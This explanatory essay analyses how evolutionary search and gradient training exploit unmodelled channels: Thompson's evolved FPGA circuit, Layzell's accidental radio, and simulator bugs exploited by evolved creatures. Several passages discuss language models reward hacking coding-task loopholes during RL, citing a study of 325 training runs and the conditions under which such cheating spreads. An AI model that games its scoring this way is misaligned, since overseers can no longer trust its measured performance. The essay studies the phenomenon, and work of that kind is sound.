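# Evolutionary search and gradient training as finders of unmodelled channels

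## Unmodelled channels and the search methods compared

An unmodelled channel is a causal route from a candidate solution to its score that the designer's model of the system leaves out. Thompson's *An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics* (1996) describes an evolutionary search that produced a chip circuit relying on cells not wired to it. OpenAI's *Nonlinear computation in deep linear networks* (2017) describes a neural network whose training software could not account for the rounding in its own arithmetic. Gradient training did not exploit this rounding, but an evolutionary search did.

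Some automated search methods use channels their designers didn't model, and others miss them. The difference matters to engineers who evolve hardware and to people who train language models by reward, since those models sometimes get the reward through loopholes in the scoring.

### The score and the designer's model

A search method needs a score, which is a number it tries to raise or lower. Evolutionary search raises fitness, reinforcement learning raises reward, and supervised training lowers loss, which measures error.

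The designer's model is whatever the designer relies on to predict how a candidate will score. It may be a set of equations or a piece of code, or just an assumption nobody wrote down, such as that two parts of a chip affect each other only through wires. Let θ stand for whatever the search varies (bits, network weights, the text of a program). Then

F(θ) = m(θ) + u(θ)

where F(θ) is the score the search receives for θ, m(θ) is the score the designer's model predicts, and u(θ) is the rest. Since u is simply F − m, the equation holds whatever the facts are. It earns its place by letting us ask which of the two terms a given method responds to.

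People who simulate physical systems have used nearly the same equation for decades. Smyl (2025), in *Implicit and explicit treatments of model error in numerical simulation*, writes the true response of a system as the model's output plus a discrepancy. *Uncertainty Quantification in Case of Imperfect Models* (2020) adds a third term for random error, and a single reading of F carries such noise too. Smyl notes that the discrepancy usually has structure, which matters here because a search can climb a structured u but not pure noise. Smyl also notes that the discrepancy has no unique split into missing physics, wrong parameters and numerical error. So u lumps together stray coupling, rounding and software bugs, and we can't tell from the score alone which of them produced a gain.

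What counts as F depends on where the scoring happens. If candidates run in a simulator, F is the number the simulator returns, m is what the designer believes the simulator computes, and a bug in the code belongs to u. If someone then builds the winning robot, the simulator becomes the model m and the real world determines F. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) formally defines a model as exploitable if it ranks one policy (a rule for choosing actions) above another while the real system ranks them the other way round. In the notation above, m(θ′) > m(θ) while F(θ′) < F(θ), so u drops by more than m rises. The paper proves that such reversals are close to unavoidable when the set of possible policies is large. A search run on m alone can therefore favour a policy because of errors in m.

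A flaw in the score differs from an unmodelled channel. In *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, Lehman, Clune and colleagues (2018) sort their stories partly by this distinction, grouping fitness functions that rewarded the wrong thing separately from runs that exposed unknown bugs. When the designer has chosen a poor fitness function, m may still be perfectly accurate and u zero. The term "evolved exploit" covers both groups. "Reward hacking" means getting a high score by means that defeat the purpose of the score. It overlaps with the use of unmodelled channels, but the two are not the same. Thompson's circuit, for example, used an unmodelled channel but was not reward hacking, because it did the job he had set.

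### Four search loops

A genetic algorithm keeps a population of encoded candidates. The encoding is the rule that turns what the search varies into a working system. Thompson used strings of 1,800 bits, each of which configured a hundred cells on a chip. He began with fifty random strings, loaded each onto the chip and measured its score. The best string went into the next generation unchanged. To produce the other forty-nine, the program picked parents by rank, with the top string expected to leave twice as many offspring as the median one. Crossover combined parts of two parents with probability 0.7, and mutation changed 2.7 bits per string on average. The process then repeated with the new generation.

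This loop needs no derivative and no theory of why one string did better than another. Selection is by rank, so the loop uses only the order of the measured values of F. The method also works on systems much larger than small circuits. In *Deep Neuroevolution*, Stanley, Clune and colleagues (2017) used it to evolve the weights of neural networks with over four million parameters.

Evolution strategies (ES) keep one parameter vector instead of a population that persists. OpenAI's *Evolution strategies as a scalable alternative to reinforcement learning* (2017) describes the method as guess and check. The program makes, say, a hundred copies of θ, adds different random noise to each, and scores every copy. It then moves θ towards the noise that did well. *ESSAM* (2026) lists the steps in a form that people now use on language models:

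θ_new = θ + α · (1/N) · Σ r̂ₙ εₙ

Here εₙ is the noise added to copy n, α sets the step size, and r̂ₙ is copy n's score minus the average, divided by the spread. ES also uses measured values of F, at N points around θ. Unlike rank selection, this version uses the size of the differences between scores as well as their order. In *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025) applied ES to every parameter of language models with billions of parameters.

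Backpropagation, by contrast, uses a derivative of m, the network as written, and never computes the derivative of u. The program runs the network forwards to compute the loss, then works backwards through the operations, multiplying their derivatives by the chain rule to get the derivative of the loss with respect to every parameter. A small step against that derivative lowers the loss. Programmers wrote the derivative rule for each operation, and the rule for addition is the one for exact addition, however the machine rounds. Measured quantities do enter the calculation, because the forward pass supplies the values at which the program evaluates the derivatives.

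Backpropagation takes far less computation than ES. In preliminary experiments on recognising handwritten digits, OpenAI's ES team found that estimating the gradient with ES could be as much as 1,000 times slower than backpropagation. But backpropagation on its own suffices only when the loss is a deterministic, differentiable function of the parameters, as Schulman, Heess and colleagues point out in *Gradient Estimation Using Stochastic Computation Graphs* (2015). A game score or the result of a test suite usually doesn't meet that condition.

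Policy gradients deal with that case. The network now gives probabilities over actions, which for a language model means probabilities over answers. The program samples some actions, measures the reward R(x) of each action x, and changes the parameters so that the better-rewarded actions become more likely. If F(θ) is the average reward under the probabilities p(x; θ), then

∇F(θ) = E[ R(x) ∇ log p(x; θ) ]

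where ∇ is the derivative with respect to θ and E an average over sampled actions. The derivation is short. Write the average reward as the sum of p(x; θ)R(x) over all actions and differentiate. Only p depends on θ, and ∇p equals p times ∇ log p. The reward is never differentiated.

Backpropagation still runs in this loop, but only through the network that produces the probabilities. Schulman and colleagues stress that the formula needs sample values of the reward but not its derivatives, so it works even when the reward is discontinuous or nobody knows how the environment behaves. A policy gradient thus uses derivatives of a model for the network itself and measured values of F for everything outside it. These estimates tend to be noisier than a direct derivative would be.

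"Gradient training" covers two procedures that differ in whether they can respond to an unmodelled channel. One uses a formula to estimate the gradient from sampled rewards, and the other differentiates through the reward directly. Asadulaev, Ognev and colleagues (2026), in *Value-Gradient Hypothesis of RL for LLMs*, restate a lemma showing that the two agree on average if they use the same reward function, the reward is differentiable, and each action is a mean plus random noise. If the sampling formula uses measured rewards but the direct method differentiates through the designer's model, their average results differ by the average slope of u.

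### Four conditions for exploiting a channel

Lehman and colleagues quote the philosopher Daniel Dennett's three requirements for evolution: replication, variation and differential fitness. These cover adaptation in general. For an evolutionary or gradient-based search to exploit a particular channel, four conditions have to hold.

The condition of reach is that the score must depend on the channel, so u must change as θ changes. Strictly, this dependence must appear in the quantity that drives the update. A genetic algorithm whose simulator omits electrical coupling can never evolve a circuit that uses coupling, because coupling doesn't affect any candidate's score. In backpropagation, rounding changes the loss that the program prints, but the update follows the derivative of m, which doesn't include the effect of rounding.

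The search also needs variation, meaning candidates that differ in how they use the channel. ES adds noise to parameters while policy gradients sample actions, so the two methods find different behaviour. In OpenAI's example, the video game Montezuma's Revenge, a network with random parameters is very unlikely to reach the first key, while random actions occasionally do. Experimenters can also supply the variation themselves, as in the rounding experiment, where they scaled the network's signals down to the tiny range where rounding has an effect.

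Sampling more answers from a language model can raise the chance that at least one uses a loophole. If each answer independently has a 1% chance of using it, the chance that at least one does is about 15% with 16 answers and about 47% with 64. If the chance per answer is zero, taking more samples doesn't help.

The third condition is signal, meaning that the gain from the channel must stand out from noise. Thompson's early attempts failed when he scored only whether the output voltage was above or below a threshold. He succeeded with a graded score, and he warned that evaluations must be accurate enough that small improvements are not "swamped by noise". Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a policy-gradient method for language models, can also lack a signal. It samples several answers to one prompt, subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward, and divides by the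 spread. The formula, given by Asadulaev and colleagues, implies that reward contributes nothing to the update when all the answers in a group earn the same reward. But a rare success in a failing group gets a strong push. If one answer in sixteen earns 1 and the rest earn 0, the successful answer gets a weight of nearly 4, and each of the others gets roughly −0.25.

The last condition is retention, which means the gain survives later updates. Thompson's program copied the best string unchanged into the next generation, so mutation could not destroy a lucky find. ES keeps no such copy. It discards each noisy candidate after using its score to shift θ slightly, so a gain has to hold up across a neighbourhood of parameter settings. GRPO's standard objective penalises KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, and this pulls the trained model back towards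 the original. A gain that needs behaviour far from the original has to outweigh the penalty.

A channel that fails on any one of these conditions stays unexploited, however strong it is on the other three.

### Whether, how likely, and with what result

Discussions of evolved exploits tend to conflate three questions: whether a method can find a channel at all, how likely it is to find it in a given run, and what the resulting solution is like. Evidence on one question is often poor evidence on the others.

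A single success shows that a method can find an unmodelled channel. A failure shows much less, because the run may have been too short or the noise too large. Showing that a method cannot find a channel requires an argument from reach or variation, of the kind available for backpropagation and rounding. Most of the famous cases show only what a method can do. Lehman and colleagues asked researchers for anecdotes, received 90 submissions, and published 32. The collection is good proof that evolutionary search can exploit bugs, but it is nearly useless for estimating how often this happens, because nobody counted the runs in which nothing odd occurred.

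Estimating how likely a search is to find an unmodelled channel requires repeated runs, which have only recently become available in large numbers. In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) carried out 325 reinforcement-learning runs on coding tasks with loopholes, using two small language models. They recorded the first training step at which at least half of the sampled answers exploited a loophole. Models that cheated more before training sometimes took substantially longer to reach that point than models that cheated less. The same starting model also behaved very differently when the researchers changed the learning rate, the order of the tasks or the number of answers per prompt. With more answers per prompt, models reached that point earlier, as expected from the arithmetic on sample size.

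Chance also had a large effect. When Deng and colleagues used five runs of a training set-up to predict the median takeover step in five more runs of the same set-up, the prediction was off by about 24% on average. The study covered only two loopholes and two models, so the percentages may not transfer to larger systems. Still, the runs show that knowing a model can exploit a loophole doesn't tell us whether or when exploitation will dominate.

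The solution a method finds depends heavily on inductive bias, the tendency of a method and its encoding to reach some high-scoring solutions rather than others. Two methods can produce networks that do the same task equally well but differ in other respects. *ES Is More Than Just a Traditional Finite-Difference Approximator* (2017) compared simulated humanoid walkers and found those trained by policy gradients significantly less robust to small changes in their parameters than those trained by ES. The experiment did not involve unmodelled channels, but if the difference carries over, ES would have difficulty keeping an exploit that works only at one exact parameter setting, even when it can find it.

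## Evolution scored on real hardware and in simulators

Engineers who evolve circuits can score each candidate by building it in hardware and measuring it, or they can simulate the candidates and build only the winner of the whole run. Layzell (1998), in *The ‘Evolvable Motherboard’*, follows Hugo de Garis in calling these intrinsic and extrinsic evolution. The choice determines which channels can affect the score. On a real chip, the score can depend on anything physical that influences the output pin, including effects nobody has an equation for, while in a simulator it can depend only on the code, which may do things its author never intended.

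### Thompson's tone discriminator

Adrian Thompson, at the University of Sussex, wanted a circuit that could tell a 1 kHz square wave from a 10 kHz one by outputting a steady 5 volts for one and 0 volts for the other. He used a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip whose logic and wiring the user sets by writing bits into its memory. Thompson used a 10 × 10 corner of the chip's 64 × 64 cells. Each cell can exchange signals with its four neighbours and compute a logic function of two or three inputs. Eighteen bits per cell set the function and what the cell sends in each direction, so 1,800 bits describe each candidate circuit.

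Thompson allowed neither a clock nor a resistor and capacitor to time the wave against, either of which would have made the task trivial. A cell responds within a few nanoseconds, while the waves have periods of 1 and 0.1 milliseconds, so the circuit had to measure intervals much longer than its cells' response times. Many people thought this was impossible.

Thompson also dropped the usual rules of digital design. Designers restrict feedback loops and synchronise signals so that transistors settle fully high or fully low, because the model of ideal logic gates predicts what a chip will do only when they do. Thompson let the genetic algorithm connect cells in any way the hardware permitted. He did not need to filter for sensible designs, because the chip's internal links run only one way and so no string of bits could damage it.

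Evaluating one candidate took five seconds. The program reset the chip, loaded the bits and played ten half-second tones, five at each frequency, in random order. An analogue integrator added up the output voltage over each tone. If iₜ is the integrator's reading at the end of tone t, then, leaving aside a constant factor,

fitness = | k₁ · Σ iₜ (1 kHz tones) − k₂ · Σ iₜ (10 kHz tones) |

The score grows with the gap between the average output voltages for the two tones, regardless of which is higher. With 50 strings and 5,000 generations, the run needed about 250,000 evaluations. At five seconds each, these would take just over two weeks, and Thompson gives the total as two to three weeks.

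This score took more work to get right than most retellings suggest. An all-or-nothing threshold score had already failed. Thompson set k₁ to 1/30,730.746 and k₂ to 1/30,527.973 so that a circuit that copied its input to its output would score zero. The ratio of these constants implies that the integrator's reading was about 0.7% higher for a copied 1 kHz wave than for a copied 10 kHz wave. With both constants at 1, this difference gave such circuits a positive score, and they became what Thompson calls an inescapable local optimum, because the small changes open to the search only made them worse.

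So an unmodelled channel ran through the measuring equipment before the experiment had produced a working circuit. Thompson noticed the channel because the results were useless, and he closed it by calibration.

An oscilloscope on the output pin recorded how the circuit developed. The best of the fifty random strings gave a constant 5 volts and scored slightly above zero because of noise. By generation 220 the best circuit copied its input, with a fast ripple on the high half of the wave. The chip's logic could not follow a ripple that fast, so the output was hovering a little below the normal high voltage, a state that a purely digital description leaves out.

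By generation 650 the output stayed high for most of the 1 kHz tone but still copied the 10 kHz tone. By generation 1,100 the response to the 1 kHz tone was almost perfect. At generation 1,400 that response was gone, but the output was now mostly high for one tone and mostly low for the other. Thompson says the waveforms at generation 2,550 would strike a digital designer as absurd. By generation 2,800 the polarity had flipped, which did not affect the score because the formula takes an absolute value. The trace looked perfect at generation 3,500, and the last rare spikes disappeared around generation 4,100.

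This history helps explain why the threshold score failed. For hundreds of generations, the improvements were shifts in the average voltage of a messy, rippling signal. A score that recorded only whether the output was above or below the threshold would have missed many of them.

### What the clamping test found

To see how the final circuit worked, Thompson first traced every route through wires and function units that could lead to the output. Only about half of the cells and wires lay on such a route. He then looked for the largest set of cells he could fix at constant values without harming the circuit's behaviour. A program picked a cell at random, fixed its function output at 0 or 1 and measured the score again. If the score fell, the program undid the change. Otherwise it kept the cell fixed and tried another.

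Thirty-two cells could not be frozen without affecting the circuit, and some of these had no wired path to the output. Freezing one of the unwired cells, in the top-left corner, produced stray pulses or a short delay when the tone changed. Freezing the function output of another, towards the bottom right, badly degraded the circuit, even though that output was not connected to anything. Two working connections passed through the same cell, so the frozen unit was right beside live signals.

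Thompson concluded that these cells had to affect the others by some means besides the normal wires, probably a very local interaction with their neighbours. He named the power-supply wiring and electromagnetic coupling as possible mechanisms, but the experiment did not distinguish between them.

Retellings often present the possibility as a finding. Lehman and colleagues, in a collection of anecdotes they describe as fact-checked, write that evolution "had learned to leverage some type of subtle electromagnetic coupling". Layzell, who worked in the same school at Sussex, was more careful, writing in 1998 that it was not certain why those cells mattered.

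The unwired cells may not be the most important oddity, because they don't explain how a handful of gates that switch in nanoseconds can measure a millisecond. Bird and Layzell, in *The Evolved Radio and its Implications*, report that later analysis traced the timing to a subtle analogue property of the chip that changed signal delays according to the input frequency. They suggest the cause was parasitic capacitance, which is stray storage of charge in parts not meant to store it, but again say only "possibly". It is safe to say that the circuit depended on physical effects outside the digital model, and the evidence for this is much better than the evidence for any particular cause.

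### Temperature, location and other chips

If a circuit relies on an unmodelled effect, nobody has specified the range of conditions over which that effect stays the same. Thompson tested how temperature affected his evolved circuit by warming the chip to 43.0 °C with a 60-watt light bulb and cooling it to 23.5 °C by opening the laboratory windows. At both temperatures, the output pulsed to the wrong level for a small part of the time. The circuit worked perfectly across the 10-degree range in which it had evolved.

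The circuit also worked on tones that were not used to evolve it. At its usual temperature, it gave a steady 5 volts for every frequency tested above 4.5 kHz and a steady 0 volts for those below 1.6 kHz. Whatever its physical mechanism, it implemented a fairly general rule about frequency and did not respond correctly only to the two test signals.

Thompson then loaded the final population onto a different 10 × 10 region of the same chip. The previous best circuit lost about 7% of its score, but another member of the population came within 0.1% of a perfect score, and a hundred more generations restored perfect performance. When he moved the new population back to the original region, the best circuit again got worse, but another one worked perfectly.

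Layzell says in his summary that the circuit failed to work on another chip or another area of the same chip. He isn't necessarily wrong, because a 7% loss may well count as failure for a detector that is supposed to be perfect. But his wording suggests that the circuit depended entirely on one patch of silicon, when it kept most of its score after the move.

As a remedy, Thompson proposed scoring each candidate on about ten chips from separate batches, held at different temperatures and supply voltages. This would change the score F itself, so that a gain peculiar to one chip would count for little, while an effect common to all ten could still help. He aimed to keep the useful physical effects and eliminate reliance on fragile ones, but admitted that this might not work.

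Few people could repeat this work for about two decades, because Xilinx discontinued the chip family and manufacturers stopped documenting the bits that configure their chips. The work resumed after hobbyists and researchers reverse-engineered the Lattice iCE40, a cheap modern FPGA. Whitley, Yoder and Carpenter (2021) used 96 of its logic blocks, with no clock, in *Resurrecting FPGA Intrinsic Analog Evolvable Hardware*.

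They first checked how much nominally identical chips differ by loading a simple hand-designed oscillator, a chain of blocks firing in sequence, onto four of them. It ran at 9.503, 9.912, 9.538 and 9.365 MHz, a spread of nearly 6%. Digital designers can usually ignore such variation because a clock keeps it from affecting the circuit's output, but it can change how an evolved circuit without a clock behaves.

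Whitley and colleagues then evolved a pulse oscillator and moved the winning circuit to three other chips. It produced no measurable output on two of them and ran at a completely different frequency, around 30 kHz, on the third. Heating the original chip to 62 °C raised the frequency by several orders of magnitude until the output dropped to zero, and the evolved behaviour returned when the chip cooled. This circuit was more fragile than Thompson's, but the comparison is loose because the task, the chip and the size of the move all differ.

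The oscillator could also score well without producing evenly spaced pulses, because the apparatus counted the pulses in one second and rewarded a count close to the target. The winning circuit's output stayed high except for dips at irregular intervals, and its measured frequency varied by up to 100 Hz. Whitley and colleagues list the one-second count as one of several possible explanations for the instability.

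*Evolving Hardware by Direct Bitstream Manipulation of a Modern FPGA* (2021) replicated Thompson's tone experiment on the iCE40 and reports evolving a working discriminator, with over 130 times more reconfigurations per second than earlier approaches. This confirms that intrinsic evolution can solve the task on a second kind of chip. A clamping test is needed to determine whether unwired cells matter here, as they did in Thompson's circuit.

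### The evolvable motherboard and the evolved radio

Thompson couldn't freely probe the inside of his FPGA, which is one reason its workings stayed obscure. To get round this, Layzell built a test bed called the evolvable motherboard, a matrix of about 1,500 electronic switches with sockets for plug-in components. It let evolution wire up individual transistors and let the experimenter take measurements at any point in the circuit.

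One of his first tasks was a NOT gate, which gives a high output for a low input and a low output for a high input. Nothing worked until around generation 2,030, when a circuit began to score consistently above zero. Within 50 generations the behaviour was nearly perfect. On paper the circuit should not have worked, because a transistor circuit like this needs a path to 0 volts and evolution had left the 0-volt line unconnected.

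Layzell found the missing path in the oscilloscope he was using to watch the output. A small current through the instrument's 10-million-ohm internal resistance to ground completed the circuit. When he unplugged the oscilloscope, the gate stopped working. Bird and Layzell report that the circuit also worked in a simulation with a resistor in place of the oscilloscope. The path was ordinary electronics, but Layzell had not counted the oscilloscope as part of the circuit. Unlike in Thompson's case, the experimenters identified the channel and confirmed its role.

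The gate also shows that a circuit can depend on an unmodelled channel without depending on quirks of its components. When Layzell swapped the transistor board for others, the scores hardly changed.

The evolved radio came out of a later experiment on the same equipment. Layzell wanted an oscillator running at 25 kHz, made from ten transistors and no capacitors. Transistor networks hardly ever oscillate by chance, and preliminary runs that rewarded only the frequency and amplitude of oscillation confirmed how unlikely it was. To get evolution started he decided to reward the size of the output signal even if it was only noise. Bird and Layzell give the score as

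fitness = a + k · (f_min / f_max) · (f_target − |f_target − f|)

for frequencies above 60 Hz, and just a below that. Here a is the average amplitude and f the average frequency over 20 samples, and k is a constant. The ratio of the lowest to the highest sampled frequency rewards a steady tone. The 60 Hz limit was there to keep out the 50 Hz hum of the British mains supply, so the experimenters had foreseen one form of electrical pick-up and blocked it.

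Ten of the 20 runs produced real oscillators, within 1% of the target. Some other circuits scored well but did not oscillate stably when Layzell checked them with an oscilloscope. They put out a weak signal of 10 to 50 millivolts whose frequency changed rapidly. These circuits seem to have been amplifying radio waves from nearby computers, and the waves were steady enough over the two-millisecond sampling period to earn a good score. Tracks on the printed circuit board acted as the aerial. They led to an open switch, whose resistance of at least 100 million ohms allowed the circuits to pick up very faint signals. Bringing a hand near many of the non-oscillating circuits raised their output voltage, which fits this explanation.

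This happened because the score rewarded amplitude whatever its source and the designers' model of the circuit left out radio reception. It counts as reward hacking, since Layzell wanted an oscillator and got a circuit that amplified noise from other machines. Layzell had loosened the score because a stricter one gave evolution nothing to select on.

People retold the result as an invention. Boing Boing's *An experiment in self-evolving circuits spontaneously invented the radio* (2002) quotes Bird saying that one sudden key mutation probably made reception possible. Bird was guessing about how reception began, and nobody had reconstructed the steps.

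A few of the genuine oscillators from the same work, which are less well known, stopped when someone disconnected a soldering iron on a nearby bench from the mains, despite good laboratory power supplies and extensive filtering. Reloading a stopped circuit restarted it, whether the iron was on or off, but only if the program set the switches in the original order. The circuit apparently needed some starting condition, such as a particular charge, that only that sequence produced. Swapping transistors for nominally identical ones shifted the output frequency by as much as 30%.

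### Exploits inside simulators

Bird and Layzell conclude that a simulation could hardly have produced the radio, because a programmer has to specify in advance how the environment acts on each part. Layzell describes an earlier oscillator that Thompson evolved in a simulation of 100 logic gates, each with a delay of about a nanosecond. It too had to produce a slow rhythm from fast parts, and it did so by combining two fast oscillations whose small difference in frequency produced a slow beat. This ingenious mechanism used only behaviour already built into the simulated gates.

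The argument holds for physical channels. But a simulator that leaves out part of reality can still behave in ways its author did not foresee, because the author may be wrong about what the code does.

Lehman and colleagues recount that when Karl Sims evolved virtual creatures to swim in the 1990s, some exploited an unmodelled channel, the numerical integration error in his simulator. The simulator at first used Euler's method, which advances time in small steps and treats velocities and forces as constant within each step. This worked well for ordinary motion, but errors could accumulate when motion was fast. Some creatures evolved to twitch small body parts very quickly, which propelled them through the water at unrealistic speeds.

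A textbook case makes the free energy visible. Take a weight on a frictionless spring that swings with angular frequency ω, and simulate it with Euler's method in steps of length Δt. Its energy should stay constant. Working through one step shows that the method multiplies the energy by

1 + (ω Δt)²

every time. If ωΔt is 0.01, the gain is a hundredth of a percent per step. If the weight swings ten times as fast, the gain is one percent per step. The error is systematic and grows with the square of the speed of swinging, so a search that rewards distance has a slope to climb towards faster twitching. Sims's creatures were more complicated than a spring, but this is the kind of error involved.

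Nick Cheney and colleagues found a related channel when they evolved soft robots made of many small cells. To save computing time, their simulator used longer time steps for bodies with fewer cells. Evolution produced bodies of only a few cells, and the long time step let their bottom cells sink into the ground before the simulator detected a collision. The simulator corrected the overlap by pushing the body upwards, and repeated pushes made the robot vibrate and drift quickly across the ground. The channel ran from body size through the time step to the collision code, so in effect the robot's body determined how accurately it was simulated, and the least accurately simulated bodies scored highest.

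In 1997 Robert Feldt tried to evolve a controller for the brakes that stop an aircraft landing on a carrier. He expected the search to take many generations, but almost perfect solutions appeared at once, even for heavy bombers. He could find no fault in the evolutionary program and began to suspect the simulator. The channel was the limited range of a stored number. The solutions applied forces too large for the computer to store, so the number overflowed to zero and the simulator recorded no stress on the aircraft or its pilot.

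Simulated evolution can fail even when the simulator has no bug. Layzell gives the example of a common transistor, the BC109, whose current gain most simulators set at 350. In real samples it ranges from 200 to 800. A circuit evolved in simulation can rely on the value being 350, and such a circuit is very unlikely to work when built. The simulator computes exactly what its author expects, so u is zero during the search and becomes nonzero only when the real transistor determines the score.

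### The four conditions in two cases

Exploiting a channel requires reach, variation, signal and retention. Thompson's circuit and Cheney's robots both came to depend on a channel, so all four conditions should hold in each, but the hardware case, Thompson's circuit, is less straightforward.

Thompson's set-up clearly provided reach, because the integrator measured the real output voltage, so any physical influence on that voltage entered the score. It also provided plenty of variation. Every cell keeps its 18 bits in the string whether or not wires lead from it to the output. At 2.7 mutations per string, each generation of 49 new strings would average about 1.3 mutations per cell.

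It is harder to establish that these cells gave selection a signal to act on. When Thompson clamped cells in the top-left corner, the loss from each was too small for his automatic test to detect, although the test used longer evaluations than the evolutionary run had. The damage became obvious only after the program had clamped several of these cells, and he had to finish by watching the oscilloscope for minutes at a time. If the longer test could not detect one such cell's contribution, selection during the run could hardly have favoured it. More likely, these cells happened to be in some state while evolution adjusted the rest of the circuit around them, so the circuit came to depend on them without evolution having selected them for their effect.

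Clamping the bottom-right cell, by contrast, did severe damage that selection could easily have acted on. The popular account, in which evolution discovered and used a hidden physical effect, could therefore be right about this cell and wrong about the others. Clamping shows only what the finished circuit depends on. Showing that selection had favoured the coupling would require finding a change among the circuit's ancestors that improved the score through that coupling.

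Useful effects persisted partly because the best string was copied into the next generation and partly because the laboratory conditions barely changed. Every evaluation used the same corner of the same chip, within a few degrees of the same temperature, so an effect that helped in one generation was still there in the next. The population had also converged on very similar strings by the time the score began to rise.

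The soft-robot case is simpler. The search varied the number of cells, and body size affected the time step, so the search could change the score through this channel. Fast drifting greatly improves the score of a robot judged on how it moves, and nothing in the account suggests that noise obscured the gain. The collision code also responded the same way each time, which made the gain easy to keep. Cheney's team ended the exploit by increasing the damping on contact with the ground, raising the minimum body size and changing how the program calculated the time step. After those changes, further search could not find a way to get free energy from a small body.

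Designs evolved in simulators and on real hardware differ in where they work. Anyone who runs the same faulty simulator can reproduce the drifting robot, but a real robot of that shape would not move. Thompson's circuit did distinguish the tones on a real chip, but another user would need to check that it works on their own.

These cases don't show how often such things happen, because the anthology collects only surprises. For Layzell's oscillator work, though, we know that 10 of 20 runs produced the oscillator he wanted, so if the radios came from the same set, they account for at most half of the runs. Bird and Layzell do not say how many of the other ten produced radios and how many failed.

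## What backpropagation can and cannot detect

Evolutionary search found the hidden routes in Thompson's chip and Cheney's simulator using only each candidate's score. Backpropagation works mainly from the program's text, because it applies the chain rule to the operations as written.

The derivative that backpropagation computes depends on how a function is written as well as on what the function computes. *On the Correctness of Automatic Differentiation for Neural Networks with Machine-Representable Parameters* (Lee, Park and Aiken, 2023) gives an example using ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. The expression ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) always equals x, so its slope is 1 everywhere. But ReLU has a corner at zero, where no slope exists, and training software such as TensorFlow and PyTorch uses 0 there by convention. At x = 0, the chain rule therefore gives 0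 for the whole expression instead of the correct slope of 1.

Such errors hardly ever matter. Lee and colleagues prove that if every unit in a network has its own bias (an added constant), backpropagation gives the correct derivative wherever one exists. The share of parameter settings without a derivative is at most the number of corners in the network divided by the number of values a parameter can take. With a million ReLUs and 32-bit numbers, this limit is about 0.02%. The proof restricts the parameters to values a machine can store but assumes exact arithmetic, so it does not cover errors in the machine's arithmetic.

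To place those errors, it helps to separate the program as written from the designer's beliefs about it. Let s(θ) be the score that the written program, given its actual data, would produce with exact arithmetic. The unmodelled part of the score then splits in two:

u(θ) = [ s(θ) − m(θ) ] + [ F(θ) − s(θ) ]

The difference s − m consists of what the designer got wrong about the code or the data. The difference F − s consists of effects that arise only when a machine runs the code or when the output interacts with the world. Backpropagation differentiates s, so it can respond to s − m but provides no derivative of F − s. In OpenAI's rounding experiment, the designer's model was the network as written, so s equalled m and all of u was in F − s.

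### A linear network with nonlinear arithmetic

A linear layer multiplies its inputs by weights and adds constants. Several linear layers in a row are mathematically equivalent to one, so networks normally have a nonlinear operation, such as ReLU, between layers. OpenAI left these operations out and asked whether rounding could provide the nonlinearity instead.

The network used 32-bit floating-point numbers, which have 1 bit for the sign, 8 for the exponent and 23 for the fraction. The smallest positive number in the normal format, min, is 2⁻¹²⁶, or about 10⁻³⁸. Just above min, neighbouring numbers are millions of times closer together than min is to zero. Some hardware fills the gap below min with less precise values called denormals, but TensorFlow switched these off for all its own operations except matrix multiplication. Any other operation with a result smaller than min returned exactly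 zero, which is called underflow.

In OpenAI's example, a = 0.4 min, b = 0.5 min and c = 1/min. In ordinary algebra, (a + b)c equals ac + bc. On the machine, a + b is 0.9 min, which underflows to 0, so (a + b)c is 0. But ac + bc is 0.4 + 0.5, or 0.9.

This example requires a machine that can represent a and b, since both are below min. Another example in the post avoids this requirement. With a = 2.5 min, b = −1.6 min and c = min, adding a and b first gives 0.9 min, which becomes 0, so the total is min. Adding b and c first gives −0.6 min, which also becomes 0, so the total is 2.5 min. The correct sum is 1.9 min.

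The written rule for differentiating (a + b)c with respect to a gives c, whatever the value of a. On the machine, raising a from 0.4 min has no effect until a reaches 0.5 min, where the result jumps from 0 to 1. That jump is a threshold, the kind of operation a linear network lacks, and the derivative rule for addition has no term for it.

The network had three layers, which mapped 784 pixels through two hidden layers of 512 units to 10 outputs, one for each digit. The code divides the first layer's output by 2¹²⁵ and multiplies the final output by 2¹²⁵, with the constants in between scaled to match. The scaling cancels in exact arithmetic, but in floating point an activation of 1 becomes twice the smallest normal 32-bit number, and anything strictly between −0.5 and 0.5 becomes zero.

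OpenAI tested the network on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. When trained with backpropagation, the linear network classified 94% of the training images and 92% of the test images correctly. When trained with ES and activations small enough to underflow, it reached over 99% on the training images and 96.7% on the test images. ES could use the underflow threshold because it scored noisy copies of the network as the machine ran them.

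The training figures are better evidence than the test figures that the ES network was no longer linear, because a method can do better on test images just by generalising better. If a linear network could fit over 99% of the training digits, backpropagation should have fitted more than 94% of them. Running the ES-trained weights with underflow switched off would have checked this directly, but OpenAI reports no such run.

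OpenAI wrote that training a network to exploit these effects by backpropagation would be "difficult or impossible". The argument is good but has a small gap, because underflow does change the update. The forward pass runs on the real machine, so an activation that underflows enters later calculations as zero, and the weights it feeds get a zero derivative for that image. But the update has no term for how changing the weights would alter the underflow, so training could reach a useful threshold only by accident. The post also mentions the tiny activations only for the ES run, so the published figures may reflect a difference in activation scale as well as in training method.

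The main caveat is that the experimenters deliberately put the channel within reach. Activations in an ordinary network are far larger than 10⁻³⁸. Without that help, ES would have had to shrink the signals by a factor of about 4 × 10³⁷ and then enlarge them by the same factor, with no gain in score for going part of the way. The experiment is good evidence that ES can use rounding once someone has made it matter, but it gives no reason to expect ES to find the effect in a normal network.

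### Simulated collisions

Many engineers have to simulate contact between solid objects. A differentiable simulator is a physics program that supports backpropagation, so an engineer can compute how a robot's final score changes with each control parameter. *Do Differentiable Simulators Give Better Policy Gradients?* (Suh, Simchowitz and colleagues, 2022) compared these gradients with estimates made from sampled scores. In both cases the program adds random noise to the controls and adjusts them to improve the average score.

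In a version of their simplest example, a thrown ball scores 1 if it clears a wall and 0 if it doesn't. Let θ be the strength of the throw minus the minimum needed, and let w be a random error drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The ball clears the wall when θ + w is at least 0. At θ = 0, half the throws succeed, and at θ = 0.1 about 54% do. The average score therefore rises with a slope of about 0.4 (exactly 1/√(2π) at θ = 0).

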